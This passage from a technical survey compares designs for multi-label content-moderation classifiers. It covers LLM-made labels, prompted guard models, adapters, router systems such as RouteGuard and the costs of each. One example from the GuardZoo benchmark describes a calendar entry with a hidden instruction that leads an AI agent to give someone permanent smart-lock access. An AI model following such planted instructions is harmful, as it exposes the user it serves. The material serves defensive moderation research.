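More than a third of the unsafe samples belong to several categories, so requiring the three models to agree on the exact set of categories is a strict test. But the models may make the same mistakes, and the paper reports no human check of the labels on which they agreed. Checking a random sample of 300 of these labels would take little work. If none were wrong, the error rate among the agreed labels would almost certainly be below about 1%.

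### Labels made by language models

Hakimi and colleagues tested whether language models could replace people in labelling training data. They trained the same classifiers on either human labels or GPT-5.2 labels, then tested them against human majority votes. These are the results for one of their four encoders, averaged over ten runs.

| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Cost | Macro-F1 |
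|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 |

Training on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels also gave better results than training on the human labels with two other encoders, but worse results with the fourth (0.718 against 0.740). The GPT-5.2 labels cost about a tenth of a cent per comment, so leaving labels out saves little. An engineer could have a language model label all 160,000 texts in the earlier plan for all eight categories, probably for hundreds of dollars, and train a joint model on the complete labels.

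GPT-5.2's labels depended heavily on the wording of the questions. It marked 21.8% of comments as hostile when given the same two questions as the human annotators, which asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With a single general question, it marked 30.2%. Even with two questions, it flagged far more comments about border control than the annotators did.

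Classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They made 11–30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would therefore catch fewer of these classifiers' errors.

Language models' labelling mistakes matter more for rare categories. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 Mini's labels matched human ones on 86.4% of 7,838 texts. Most of its errors were false alarms, and the published figures imply that it marked about 18% of the non-hateful texts as hate. If it had the same error rates on 10,000 texts of which 100 were hateful, about 1,800 of its positive labels would be wrong and about 90 right. Ordinary harmless messages are probably easier to judge than the benchmark's texts, but even a 2% false-alarm rate would produce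 more wrong positives than right ones.

People can correct the labels most likely to be wrong. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a language model to label discussions among programmers and a second model, trained on human labels, to predict which of the first model's labels were wrong. Human annotators then decided the flagged cases. Unlike GuardZoo's procedure, this one could catch a mistake that several language models all make.

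Showing annotators the model's labels also saves time. In a small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts. Without the model's labels, the work took about 50% longer and the two people agreed slightly less. They may have agreed more with the labels in view only because both tended to accept them, so the labels for a final test should come from people who haven't seen the model's.

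Such a test set takes a lot of work to label for either design. One person would need about 720 hours to mark eight categories on 100,000 random comments, which would include about 300 threats at the Wikipedia base rate.

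## Prompted language models: one question per category or one for all

A language model can judge a text against a written policy with few or no training labels, although the engineer still needs labelled texts to set thresholds and test the system. The engineer can use a separate design, sending K prompts for each text with one harm category's policy in each, or a joint design, listing all K policies in one prompt and asking which ones the text violates.

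The K prompts, one per category, usually go to the same model, so the categories share all its parameters, as in Goldzycher's system that takes a category's description as input. But the model answers each prompt separately, so rewording the threat policy cannot change the score for insults, as it can when a single long prompt covers every category.

### What each format returns

*ShieldGemma* (2024) describes guard models that check one policy at a time. The prompt contains the user's message, then one policy, such as a ban on content that promotes hate based on race or religion, and asks for an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No". The system turns the probabilities of these two words into a score:

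p = [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α]

LL is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the word, T is a temperature, and α is a constant that represents uncertainty. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest going to other words. With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Raising T to 2 lowers the score to 0.63, while keeping T at 1 and raising α to 0.1 lowers it to 0.70. Each policy gets its own score, so an engineer can set a threshold for each category, as with trained detectors.

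Llama Guard, a series of guard models from Meta, normally uses one prompt for all categories. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) shows the policy part of the prompt, which lists the unsafe content categories between an opening and a closing marker. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The probability of "unsafe" is a score for the whole text, so the engineer can use it to adjust how strict the model is overall. But the engineer can only include a category or leave it out, not set a separate threshold for it. To get category scores, the engineer could put one category in the prompt at a time and use the probability of "unsafe" for each.

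Qwen3Guard, a similar series from Alibaba, has a third verdict, "controversial". *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested it in a strict mode that counts this verdict as harmful. This mode, too, applies to all categories at once.

Two other formats get a score for each category from one prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) shows a prompt with a named field for each policy, which the model fills with "yes" or "no", and applies a threshold to a label's probability. If the model fills the fields in order, later answers depend on earlier ones, as in a classifier chain. The text in the earlier example has a 0.3 chance of being a threat, and a threshold for threats should be applied to that probability. But an accurate model would give "threat" a probability of 0.5 after writing "yes" for insult, and zero after writing "no".

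*Koa-decision* (2026) avoids the sequence by reading every label's score from the model's probabilities for a single word. It trains the model to spread probability over every label that applies. However, the scores add up to one, as in any softmax, so three categories that clearly apply may get only 0.33 each, the same as a label with a one-in-three chance of being the only correct one.

| Format | Prompts per text | Score for each category |
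|---|---|---|
| One policy per prompt (ShieldGemma) | K | Yes, unaffected by the other answers |
| Verdict and list (Llama Guard) | 1 | No, only for the text as a whole |
| One yes/no field per policy | 1 | Yes, but later scores depend on earlier answers |
| One distribution over all labels (Koa-decision) | 1 | Yes, but the scores compete |

### Do models stop after the most obvious label?

In the Llama Guard format, a text that is both a threat and an insult gets both labels only if the model keeps writing after the first. Ma and colleagues studied how Llama 3 models produce multiple labels in tasks on emotions, moral judgements and a puzzle about the contents of boxes, with ten worked examples in each prompt. The models often wrote several labels, and the share of answers with more than one label roughly followed the share of examples with more than one. A prompt whose examples all have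 one label will therefore tend to produce one label, even for a text with three harms.

The probability distributions looked much the same whether the model went on to add another label or stopped, so a strong second candidate was little sign that another label was coming. When the models did add another label on one set of tweets labelled with emotions, it was something other than the second most probable candidate 48% to 69% of the time. An engineer therefore can't recover the missing categories by looking at which labels ranked second.

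The model's internal activations may still contain the information that its list leaves out. Ma and colleagues trained a small linear classifier on the activations of Llama 3 70B and compared it with a version of the model fine-tuned to write the labels. On moral judgements, the linear classifier had an F1 of 0.81, against 0.69 for the written labels. On emotions, it did no better (0.56 against 0.58). A fine-tuned BERT, a far smaller model, scored higher than either method on both datasets. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and current models may handle lists better.

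A model asked to list every category can make mistakes other than stopping early. Haider, Shifat and colleagues (2024), in *BANTH*, asked GPT-4o which of seven kinds of hate appeared in Bangla YouTube comments written in Latin letters. It got the exact set right for 22.6% of the hateful comments, compared with 54.2% for a fine-tuned encoder. These comments average only 1.14 labels each, so at most about 14% have a second label to miss, and most of GPT-4o's errors must have other causes. GPT-4o still had the higher macro-F1, 0.361 against 0.302, probably because it didn't have to learn rare categories from the training data. Body shaming, for example, had only 68 training comments.

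### Accuracy with several policies in the prompt

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models reason about a policy supplied in the prompt before they label a text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models received several policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%, and the gpt-oss models without the safeguard models' extra training reached about 32%.

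These figures look low partly because they measure subset accuracy. If mistakes on different policies were independent, a model that was right 88% of the time on each of six policies would get all six right for 46% of texts. With ten policies, 93% on each would give about the same result. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies or the accuracy with one policy at a time, so the test can't show whether listing the policies together made the model worse.

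The order in which a prompt lists its policies can affect the verdicts. *LPG* (2026) shuffled the policies, which should not change any verdict. The accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, and that of Qwen3-4B, a general model, fell from 75.6% to 72.8%. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, its accuracy stayed at about 77%. Separate prompts avoid this problem because they have no list to reorder.

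Another experiment in the same paper suggests a risk for both designs. For each unsafe sample, the team deleted from the prompt only the policies it violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" for 64% of samples, or 82% with reasoning, but DynaGuard-8B switched for only 36%. DynaGuard-8B seems to have learned a general idea of harm that it applies regardless of which policies the prompt contains. If such a model received one policy at a time, it might answer "yes" to the question about threats because a text was hateful. An engineer can check for this by asking the threat question about insults that contain no threats.

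A long list also makes it harder to name the right policy. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev, a model that reads instructions like a language model but returns a choice or a probability instead of text. Jev was given all 41 of Facebook's hate-speech policies and asked to choose one or "no rules broken". It flagged 98% of violations but chose the right policy for only 28% of them. Adding five similar sentences with their correct policies raised that to 54%. The 41 policies are all about hate speech, so they are much easier to confuse than categories such as threats and spam.

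Shortening the list of rules helped in one test and hurt in another. In six large Reddit communities, Mazzoni and Failla kept only the rules that other comments in the data had broken. Jev then named the right rule for 46.5% of violations, up from 37.1%. On a test covering many more communities, with the list limited to rules broken in the training data, the figure fell from 35.3% to 24.1%, since the right rule was often no longer on the list.

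### Examples in the prompt and a field for each label

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) tested *in-context learning*, which means putting labelled examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them. Its multi-label test used 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon, labelled as benign, negative, toxic or spam. A post could have more than one label. For example, "FUCK this show is so good" was both benign and toxic. The prompt contained 48 labelled posts, each with a written reason and a true/false field for every label.

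Llama-3.1-8B got the exact set of labels right for 70.7% of posts, and 9.0% of its individual labels were wrong. Labeling every post only "benign" would have been exactly right for 47.9% of posts.

| Label | Posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,907 | 0.917 | 0.874 | 0.895 |
| Negative | 1,202 | 0.810 | 0.916 | 0.859 |
| Toxic | 532 | 0.845 | 0.829 | 0.837 |
| Spam | 371 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.795 |

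The precision and recall figures imply that the model assigned about 4,110 labels, compared with the annotators' 4,012, so there is no sign that it stopped after the most obvious label for each post. It probably helped that the true/false fields required an answer for every label and that the examples came from the same mixture of posts as the test.

The written reasons may have mattered as much as the fields. In a simpler test, where the model only classified posts as harmful or benign, adding reasons to the Mastodon examples cut the share of benign posts wrongly flagged from 22.4% to 1.9%. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the multi-label test without reasons, or with a separate prompt for each label. They also chose half the posts from those the same model had flagged as harmful in a first pass, so harm was more common than in ordinary traffic. Precision would be lower in ordinary traffic.

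The study uses three public datasets to compare separate prompts for toxicity, spam and negative sentiment with a pooled prompt that asks whether a text is harmful in any of these ways. The pooled prompt worked best when its examples were chosen at random. With random examples, Llama's best F1 with separate prompts was 0.971 for toxicity, 0.970 for spam and 0.959 for negative sentiment. Its best F1 with the pooled prompt was 0.918, or 0.934 when the prompt also defined the categories. Overall, the pooled prompt missed no more harmful texts than the separate prompts did, but it caused many more false alarms.

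This comparison favours the separate prompts because each was tested only on texts from its own dataset: Wikipedia comments for toxicity, text messages for spam and film reviews for sentiment. The spam prompt, for example, was never tested on harmless film reviews, some of which it might have flagged. A real platform would run all three prompts on every text, and their false alarms would add up.

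Users could add a category to the prompt with one example or a definition, without lowering accuracy on the existing categories. Getting the model to allow something it had been blocking was harder and took several consistent examples or a clear definition. DynaGuard's verdicts after the policy deletions show a similar tendency.

### Six toxicity questions asked separately

Mazzoni and Failla also used the K-question design. They asked Jev and Laya about toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks, one at a time and without definitions. They compared the six scores with those from Detoxify, a family of trained toxicity classifiers, on about 28,000 social media posts from two datasets.

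| Model | Cosine similarity to Detoxify | Mean difference per score |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.70 and 0.73 | 0.26 and 0.35 |
| Laya | 0.41 and 0.59 | 0.32 and 0.46 |

Cosine similarity measures whether two systems give the categories similar relative scores. By that measure, Jev was fairly close to Detoxify, but their scores differed on average by a quarter to a third of the scale. A platform that replaced one with the other would therefore have to set all its thresholds again.

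The test measures agreement between Jev and Detoxify. It can't measure accuracy because the posts have no human labels for these six categories, so when the two disagree on a threat, either could be right. Mazzoni and Failla also didn't ask for all six scores in one request, so the results don't show whether asking about each category separately gives better or worse scores.

### Untrained guard models on GuardZoo

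The GuardZoo benchmark from Mo and colleagues includes guard models of both kinds. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, that they got without any training on GuardZoo's 15 categories.

| Model | Safe/unsafe accuracy | Category macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 68.1 | 39.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 63.7 | 40.8 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 52.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 76.1 | 26.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.0 | 3.9 |

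ShieldGemma-9B's macro-F1 is more than ten times that of Llama Guard 3 8B, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt design. The models were trained on different taxonomies, and some of GuardZoo's categories, such as violations by AI agents, don't fit the older ones. A model that detects a harm but labels it with a category from its own taxonomy may get no credit. Mo and colleagues also don't describe how they prompted each model. After fine-tuning on GuardZoo, the two models scored within a point of each other, which suggests that unfamiliar categories caused most of the gap. ShieldGemma-27B did far worse than the smaller versions, although all three are built to answer the same kind of question.

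The macro-F1 also doesn't count false alarms on safe texts, because Mo and colleagues calculated it only on unsafe samples. ShieldGemma-9B's accuracy and its F1 for unsafe content (75.6%) imply that it flagged about four fifths of the safe samples. Asking about 15 categories and treating any "yes" as a violation could produce that result, as could a threshold that is too low.

### Tokens, caching and latency

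Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a platform has eight policies of 100 tokens each, 200 tokens of general instructions and a 300-token message to check. Using a separate prompt for each policy takes eight prompts of 600 tokens, or 4,800 in total, while one prompt with all eight policies takes 1,300.

*Prompt caching* reduces the difference in tokens processed. If several prompts begin with the same words, the server can store its computations for that beginning and reuse them. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes a version for images, recommends caching for this reason, because only the policy changes between requests about the same image. The order of the prompt is important:

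- For eight short prompts, the message should come before the policy, so that all eight share the instructions and the message.
- For one long prompt, the policies should come before the message, so that every message on the platform shares them.

The table assumes that the instructions, and the policies in the long prompt, are already cached, and that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one.

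| Design | New tokens | Cached tokens | Cost, in new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight prompts, no caching | 4,800 | 0 | 4,800 |
| One prompt, no caching | 1,300 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Eight prompts, with caching | 1,100 | 3,700 | 1,470 |
| One prompt, with caching | 300 | 1,000 | 400 |

Caching reduces the cost of both designs by about the same proportion, so eight prompts still cost about 3.7 times as much as one long prompt. Eight cached prompts cost only slightly more than one uncached long prompt. Without caching, the ratio would be closer to eight if the messages were longer and the policies shorter.

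Using a short prompt for each category can be faster than asking about all of them in one prompt. A model reads its input tokens largely in parallel but writes its output one token at a time. "Yes" is a single token, while eight named fields might take 50. At 10 milliseconds per token, writing them would take half a second. If the server has spare capacity, it can run eight short prompts at the same time, so the platform may wait little longer than for one. The advantage disappears if the model reasons before answering, because it then has to reason separately for each prompt.

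Waibl and colleagues measured 0.19 seconds per user prompt for Qwen3Guard-8B and 0.72 seconds for gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model. Eight calls in a row would take about 1.5 and 5.8 seconds, respectively. Qwen3Guard cost $0.129 per 1,000 prompts when the server handled them one at a time and $0.004 when it handled them in batches. At the lower price, eight calls per message would cost $0.032 per 1,000 messages, about a quarter of the price of one call per message without batching.

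An engineer could also combine the two designs by running the long prompt on every message and the eight short ones only on messages with a high enough overall score. If a tenth of messages reached the second step, the example would use an average of 400 + 147 = 547 tokens per message. The platform would get separate scores for the messages most likely to need them, but a threat that the first prompt missed would never reach the second step.

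## Specialist models behind a router, and the cost of running and updating each design

Trained classifiers usually need less computation than prompted language models, but how much they need still depends on the design. Suppose a system must detect eight categories using encoders the size of BERT, with about 110 million parameters each. Eight per-category detectors have 880 million parameters in total, and every text must pass through all eight encoders. A joint model processes each text once, using one encoder and eight heads with fewer than 800 parameters each. At two bytes per parameter, the eight detectors need 1.76 gigabytes of memory and the joint model needs 0.22. Either design would fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so the number of passes usually matters more than the memory.

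### What a pass costs

Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, timed several guard models on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Their fastest encoder, with 145 million parameters, took 0.019 seconds per text. Running eight such encoders one after another would take about 0.15 seconds, which is faster than the large guard model WildGuard (seven billion parameters, 0.744 seconds) but slower than YuFeng-XGuard, another large guard model (0.051 seconds).

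As with short prompts, a GPU with spare capacity could run the eight passes together with little extra delay, but a heavily loaded GPU has no spare capacity. A compact model from the same paper handled 193 requests per second when the server grouped texts into batches, so eight detectors of that size on the same GPU would handle about 24 texts per second.

Waiting for several detectors also makes slow responses more common. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a system that runs a simple classifier on a text's *embedding*, the vector that a pretrained encoder produces. With logistic regression, requests took 53 milliseconds on average, but the slowest 1% took at least 326. If a platform waits for eight such detectors, and each is independently slow on 1% of texts, 7.7% of texts will take at least 326 milliseconds.

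Such a system spends most of its time computing the embedding, which all the categories can share. On a single CPU, *LionGuard 2* embeds about 250 tokens per second, while its classifier processes about 15,000. A 300-token message therefore takes about 1.2 seconds to embed and 0.02 seconds to score in all categories. Adding another head would barely increase the processing time.

A single pass can also be enough when the model receives the categories as input. Goldzycher's system needed one pass per category description. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the names of all 14 harm categories in front of the text, each with a marker. The encoder processes the names and the text together, and one small network turns the vector at each marker into a score. The model has 0.3 billion parameters and is up to 17 times as fast as the larger guard models it was compared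 with. Its average F1 for harmful prompts is 87.7%, compared with 89.4% for the best of those models. These F1 scores are for the safe/unsafe verdict, so they don't show how well the model tells the 14 categories apart.

### Adapters share weights but usually not passes

An *adapter* is a small set of trained parameters added to a frozen model. The most common kind, *LoRA*, keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. An engineer can train one adapter per harm category and keep a single copy of the large model.

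Sharing one encoder among several LoRA adapters saves a lot of memory. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder with 396 million parameters to recognise unsafe prompts, using a LoRA adapter with 8.1 million. Eight such adapters and the shared encoder would have about 460 million parameters, compared with 3.2 billion for eight fully fine-tuned copies. LoRA need not be less accurate than full fine-tuning. When the same search picked the learning rate for each method, balanced accuracy (the mean of the recalls for safe and unsafe prompts) was 84.4% with LoRA and 84.1% with full fine-tuning.

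Adapters do not reduce the number of passes, though, because each one changes the calculations inside the encoder. The insult adapter cannot use the vectors computed with the threat adapter, so the text has to go through the encoder again. Adapters can also make each pass slightly slower. *AdapterDrop* (Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues, 2020) found a slowdown of 4–6% with an older type of adapter that adds small extra layers.

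To fix this, they left the adapters out of the lower layers so that all the tasks could share the results of those layers. With eight tasks and a 12-layer encoder, separate passes require 8 × 12 = 96 layer computations. If the first five layers have no adapters, the encoder runs those five once and each of the other seven layers eight times, for a total of 5 + 7 × 8 = 61. Rücklé and colleagues measured a speed-up of 39%, close to the reduction in layer computations, and the models kept 97.1% of their average performance on eight standard language tasks.

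| Design for eight categories | Parameters stored | Encoder passes per text |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fine-tuned encoders | 880 million | 8 |
| One encoder, eight LoRA adapters | about 130 million | 8 |
| The same, with no adapters in the first five layers | about 120 million | about 5 |
| One encoder, eight heads | 110 million | 1 |

The adapter rows assume that each full adapter is 2% of the encoder's size, as in Alderete and colleagues' experiment.

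Prompt caching could avoid the repeated passes in language models, but an ordinary LoRA adapter changes the cached computations, so one adapter can't use another's cache. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes adapters that take effect only after a particular sequence of tokens. If the text comes before that sequence, the unmodified model processes it once, and every adapter can use the same cache.

Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, built this into a widely used server program. The adapter step ran up to 58 times as fast on prompts of about 65,000 tokens, but a platform that checks short comments would gain much less. When five adapters examined the same conversation in parallel, each saved as much time as a single adapter did. The adapters had random weights, so the experiment measured only speed.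 The method doesn't carry over to BERT-type encoders, because in them every word's vector depends on the words after it.

### How a router saves passes

A router sends each text only to the specialists that seem relevant. Suppose the router and five specialists are all the same size, and 3% of 100,000 texts are harmful. The router sends each harmful text to an average of 1.5 specialists and wrongly sends 5% of the harmless texts to one. The system then needs about 109,000 passes, compared with 500,000 if every specialist processes every text and 100,000 for a joint model of the same size. The routed system therefore needs only about 9% more passes than the joint model, but all the specialists have to stay in memory.

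The router introduces another way to miss harm. If it recognises 95% of threats and the threat specialist recognises 90% of those it receives, the system catches 85.5%. Without the router, the specialist would catch 90%, assuming it does equally well on the threats the router misses. False alarms become rarer, since the system flags a harmless text only if both models mistake it for a harmful one.

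A *cascade* selects texts by difficulty instead of by type of harm, and it can miss harm in the same way. Minko and colleagues use one to send only uncertain cases to a larger guard model.

### How RouteGuard works

Mo and colleagues built a router system called RouteGuard and tested it on GuardZoo, their benchmark with 15 harm categories. It works as follows:

1. **Group the categories.** The five domains are agent safety (AI agents that break rules or act without permission), cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks.
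2. **Train an expert for each domain.** Each expert is a copy of Qwen3Guard-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. It learns to list the violated categories in its own domain, or to answer "none". The correct answer is also "none" for a text that is harmful only in another domain.
3. **Train the router.** This is another Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It writes a set of domains, such as {agent, cyber}, or an empty set if the text looks safe.
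4. **Combine the answers.** The system reports every category that any of the chosen experts names. If the router writes an empty set, or all the chosen experts answer "none", the text counts as safe.

In one GuardZoo example, a user asks an AI agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent follows it. The correct labels are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour, so the router has to call three experts. If it leaves one out, no other expert can supply that label.

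RouteGuard falls between the two basic designs. The agent and non-violent experts cover one category each, so they are per-category detectors. The other three are small joint models that cover three to five categories each. The paper's list of domains omits one of the 15 categories, terrorism and organised crime.

### RouteGuard's results

The table compares RouteGuard with single Qwen3Guard models that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data. Sizes refer to the single model or to RouteGuard's router, and scores are in per cent. As in the tests of untrained guard models, the category scores cover only the unsafe texts.

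| Size | Macro-F1, single | Macro-F1, RouteGuard | Micro-F1, single | Micro-F1, RouteGuard | Safe/unsafe accuracy, single | Safe/unsafe accuracy, RouteGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.65 | 67.76 | 69.83 | 70.58 | 87.41 | 86.28 |
| 4B | 69.93 | 70.24 | 71.27 | 71.88 | 89.17 | 89.21 |
| 8B | 70.54 | 70.99 | 71.84 | 72.21 | 88.99 | 89.19 |

RouteGuard has the higher macro-F1 at every size, but at 4B and 8B the difference is less than half a point. The test set has about 5,160 texts, so the 0.20-point difference in accuracy at 8B amounts to about ten texts. Mo and colleagues report one score per model, without repeated runs. In Alderete and colleagues' study, most models' balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 2 points across runs that differed only in their random seed. Differences as small as RouteGuard's at 4B and 8B could easily be due to chance.

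The 5.11-point gain in macro-F1 at the smallest size is harder to dismiss, but micro-F1 rose by only 0.75 points, so the improvement must be mainly in rare categories. Macro-F1 is an average over 15 categories, so the total gain across them is about 77 points. If the single model never predicted one category and RouteGuard detected it with an F1 of 77%, that category alone could account for the whole gain.

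Router quality makes a much bigger difference. Mo and colleagues also tried four simpler routers with the specialised experts. A router that looked up the most similar training texts had a macro-F1 of 48.55, and the best of the four had 58.96. All four systems did worse than the single 0.6B model.

RouteGuard did better on unfamiliar data. Mo and colleagues kept two of GuardZoo's nine sources out of training: ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and OpenAI's moderation dataset.

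| Model | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 | Safe/unsafe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3Guard-4B | 20.55 | 34.59 | 83.13 |
| Single Qwen3Guard-8B | 19.23 | 23.08 | 81.45 |
| Single Llama Guard 3 8B | 28.93 | 46.38 | 84.77 |
| RouteGuard-4B | 31.01 | 53.08 | 86.76 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 30.37 | 53.00 | 87.09 |

RouteGuard-4B beat the best single model by 2.1 points of macro-F1 and 6.7 points of micro-F1. The choice of base model made a bigger difference among the single models, where Llama Guard 3 scored almost ten points of macro-F1 higher than Qwen3Guard-8B.

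Much of RouteGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard seems to come from the router. The published accuracy and F1 for unsafe texts imply that RouteGuard-8B caught about 850 unsafe texts and the single Qwen3Guard-8B about 360. RouteGuard can flag only texts that its router passes on, so the router must have recognised at least those 850. The router is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B, and the obvious difference from the single model is that it learned to name five broad domains rather than 15 categories. This easier task may have helped it generalise better to new sources. If so, an engineer could get part of the benefit by giving a single model an extra output for the broad domain.

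### Does RouteGuard show interference?

Mo and colleagues argue that a single model suffers from interference because different threats need different decision boundaries. Their best evidence is in the table, which compares the macro-F1 of experts and single models of the same size in each domain.

| Domain | Expert, 0.6B | Single, 0.6B | Expert, 4B | Single, 4B | Expert, 8B | Single, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
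| Agent safety | 94.37 | 80.64 | 94.86 | 81.58 | 93.62 | 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 | 80.62 | 83.33 | 81.39 | 83.66 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 | 80.77 | 78.21 | 80.29 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 | 81.75 | 82.87 | 83.31 | 82.80 |
| Social risks | 70.66 | 68.94 | 70.66 | 73.45 | 71.82 | 74.23 |

The expert models do clearly better on agent safety and slightly better on cybersecurity and physical harm. Single models do better on social risks at 4B and 8B, and on non-violent misconduct at 0.6B and 4B. This pattern would make sense if interference depends on how different the harms are. Records of an AI agent's actions look nothing like hateful messages, whereas hate speech and unethical advice may share many features.

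However, these scores seem to come from an easier test than the main results. Weighted by the number of categories in each domain, the single 8B model's domain scores average 78.5. They would average 73.2 even if the missing terrorism category scored zero, but the model's macro-F1 in the main results is 70.5. Each domain's scores probably cover only the texts that belong to it, so the experts are tested as if the router made no mistakes. In that case, the agent expert could get 100% by answering "agent safety" every time, and its score of 94.37 is weak evidence of how well it avoids false alarms.

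Total size is another possible explanation. RouteGuard-0.6B has six models totaling 3.6 billion parameters. Its macro-F1 of 67.76 is about the same as that of a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 1B (67.63) and below that of ShieldGemma-2B (69.37). RouteGuard-8B has about 11 billion parameters, and every text passes through its 8B router, so it takes at least as much compute to run as the single 8B model it narrowly beats.

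To separate the effect of specialisation from that of size, Mo and colleagues trained five 0.6B experts on all the categories, varying only the random seed. For each training text, they found which group of experts gave the best combined answer, and trained a router to choose that group. With a 0.6B router and two experts per text, this system had a slightly higher macro-F1 than RouteGuard. If interference between domains harms a single model, it should harm each of these experts too. So at the smallest size, where RouteGuard's gain over a single model was largest, a system without specialists can do as well as RouteGuard.

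With a 4B router, the specialised experts did better, and the general-purpose system hardly improved. But the two routing tasks were very different. The router for the specialised experts had to recognise the subject of a text, which a larger model can do better. The router for the general-purpose experts had to predict which of five nearly identical models would happen to be right, which may be close to impossible at any size. A vote among the five general-purpose experts would have been a useful third comparison.

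In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report evidence that a single model can learn new subjects without losing old ones. They trained a guard model with and without about 20,000 examples from finance, medicine and law. The table shows each version's F1 for harmful prompts.

| Training data | Specialist test | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| With specialist examples | 93.3 | 85.7 |

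The added examples greatly improved performance on the specialist test, and the average score on public benchmarks did not fall. But ExpGuard only labels text safe or unsafe, so its new data added subjects rather than harm categories. Together with RouteGuard's mixed results, this suggests that interference is a problem for some combinations of harms, and that an engineer should test for it before building specialist models.

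### Adding or redefining a category

Policies change after a system goes into use. If a platform with an insult detector decides to detect threats as well, it has several options.

| Way to add a category | What the engineer trains | Old training texts needed | Can scores for old categories change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detector | One new model | Only as negative examples | No |
| New head on a frozen encoder | One small head | Only as negative examples | No |
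| Joint model, new data only | The whole model | None | Yes, often for the worse |
| Joint model, all data | The whole model | All | Yes |
| New expert behind a router | One expert and the router | A sample from every domain | Yes, if the router changes its choices |

A separate detector is the safest way to add a harm category, but it requires another model pass for each text, and its false alarms add to those of the other detectors. A new head on a frozen encoder takes less compute, but it can use only the features that the encoder already computes.

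Training a joint model only on the new category risks *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp loss of accuracy on what it learned before. In the earlier example with gradients of (2, 1) for insult and (−2, 1) for threat, training on threats alone would raise the insult loss by 3η per step, and nothing in the training would reverse the change to the encoder.

The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training data. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (2025) applies it to hate speech and similar behaviour, where new forms keep appearing, as with the rise in anti-Asian hate speech.

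Retraining on all the data is a more extensive update. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial guard model that its developers retrain this way whenever a new threat appears. Its score on one new category, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, rose from 21.56 to 98.98 in two rounds, and its general performance held up. A rival system that updates itself only when it detects unusual inputs scored 18.80, because it did not detect these texts as unusual and so they never triggered an update. Whichever design a platform uses, someone has to notice that a new category is needed.

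Full retraining can be fast if the encoder stays frozen. In a pilot for *LionGuard 2*, training six heads on ready-made embeddings took 60 seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 8B with LoRA took 16 hours on an A100. The fine-tuned model had a slightly lower F1 on the team's own test set (82.1% against 82.9%) but a higher one on a public test of Singaporean English (89.8% against 85.8%). When retraining takes a minute, updating only one detector saves little time. However, all the heads depend on one OpenAI embedding model, and if OpenAI changes it, the team may have to retrain and retest every head.

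Testing often takes more work than training. Retraining a whole joint model can shift its scores in every category, so engineers need to check every threshold on held-out texts, including the thresholds for rare harms with few positive examples. With separate detectors, they only need to check the category they added or changed.

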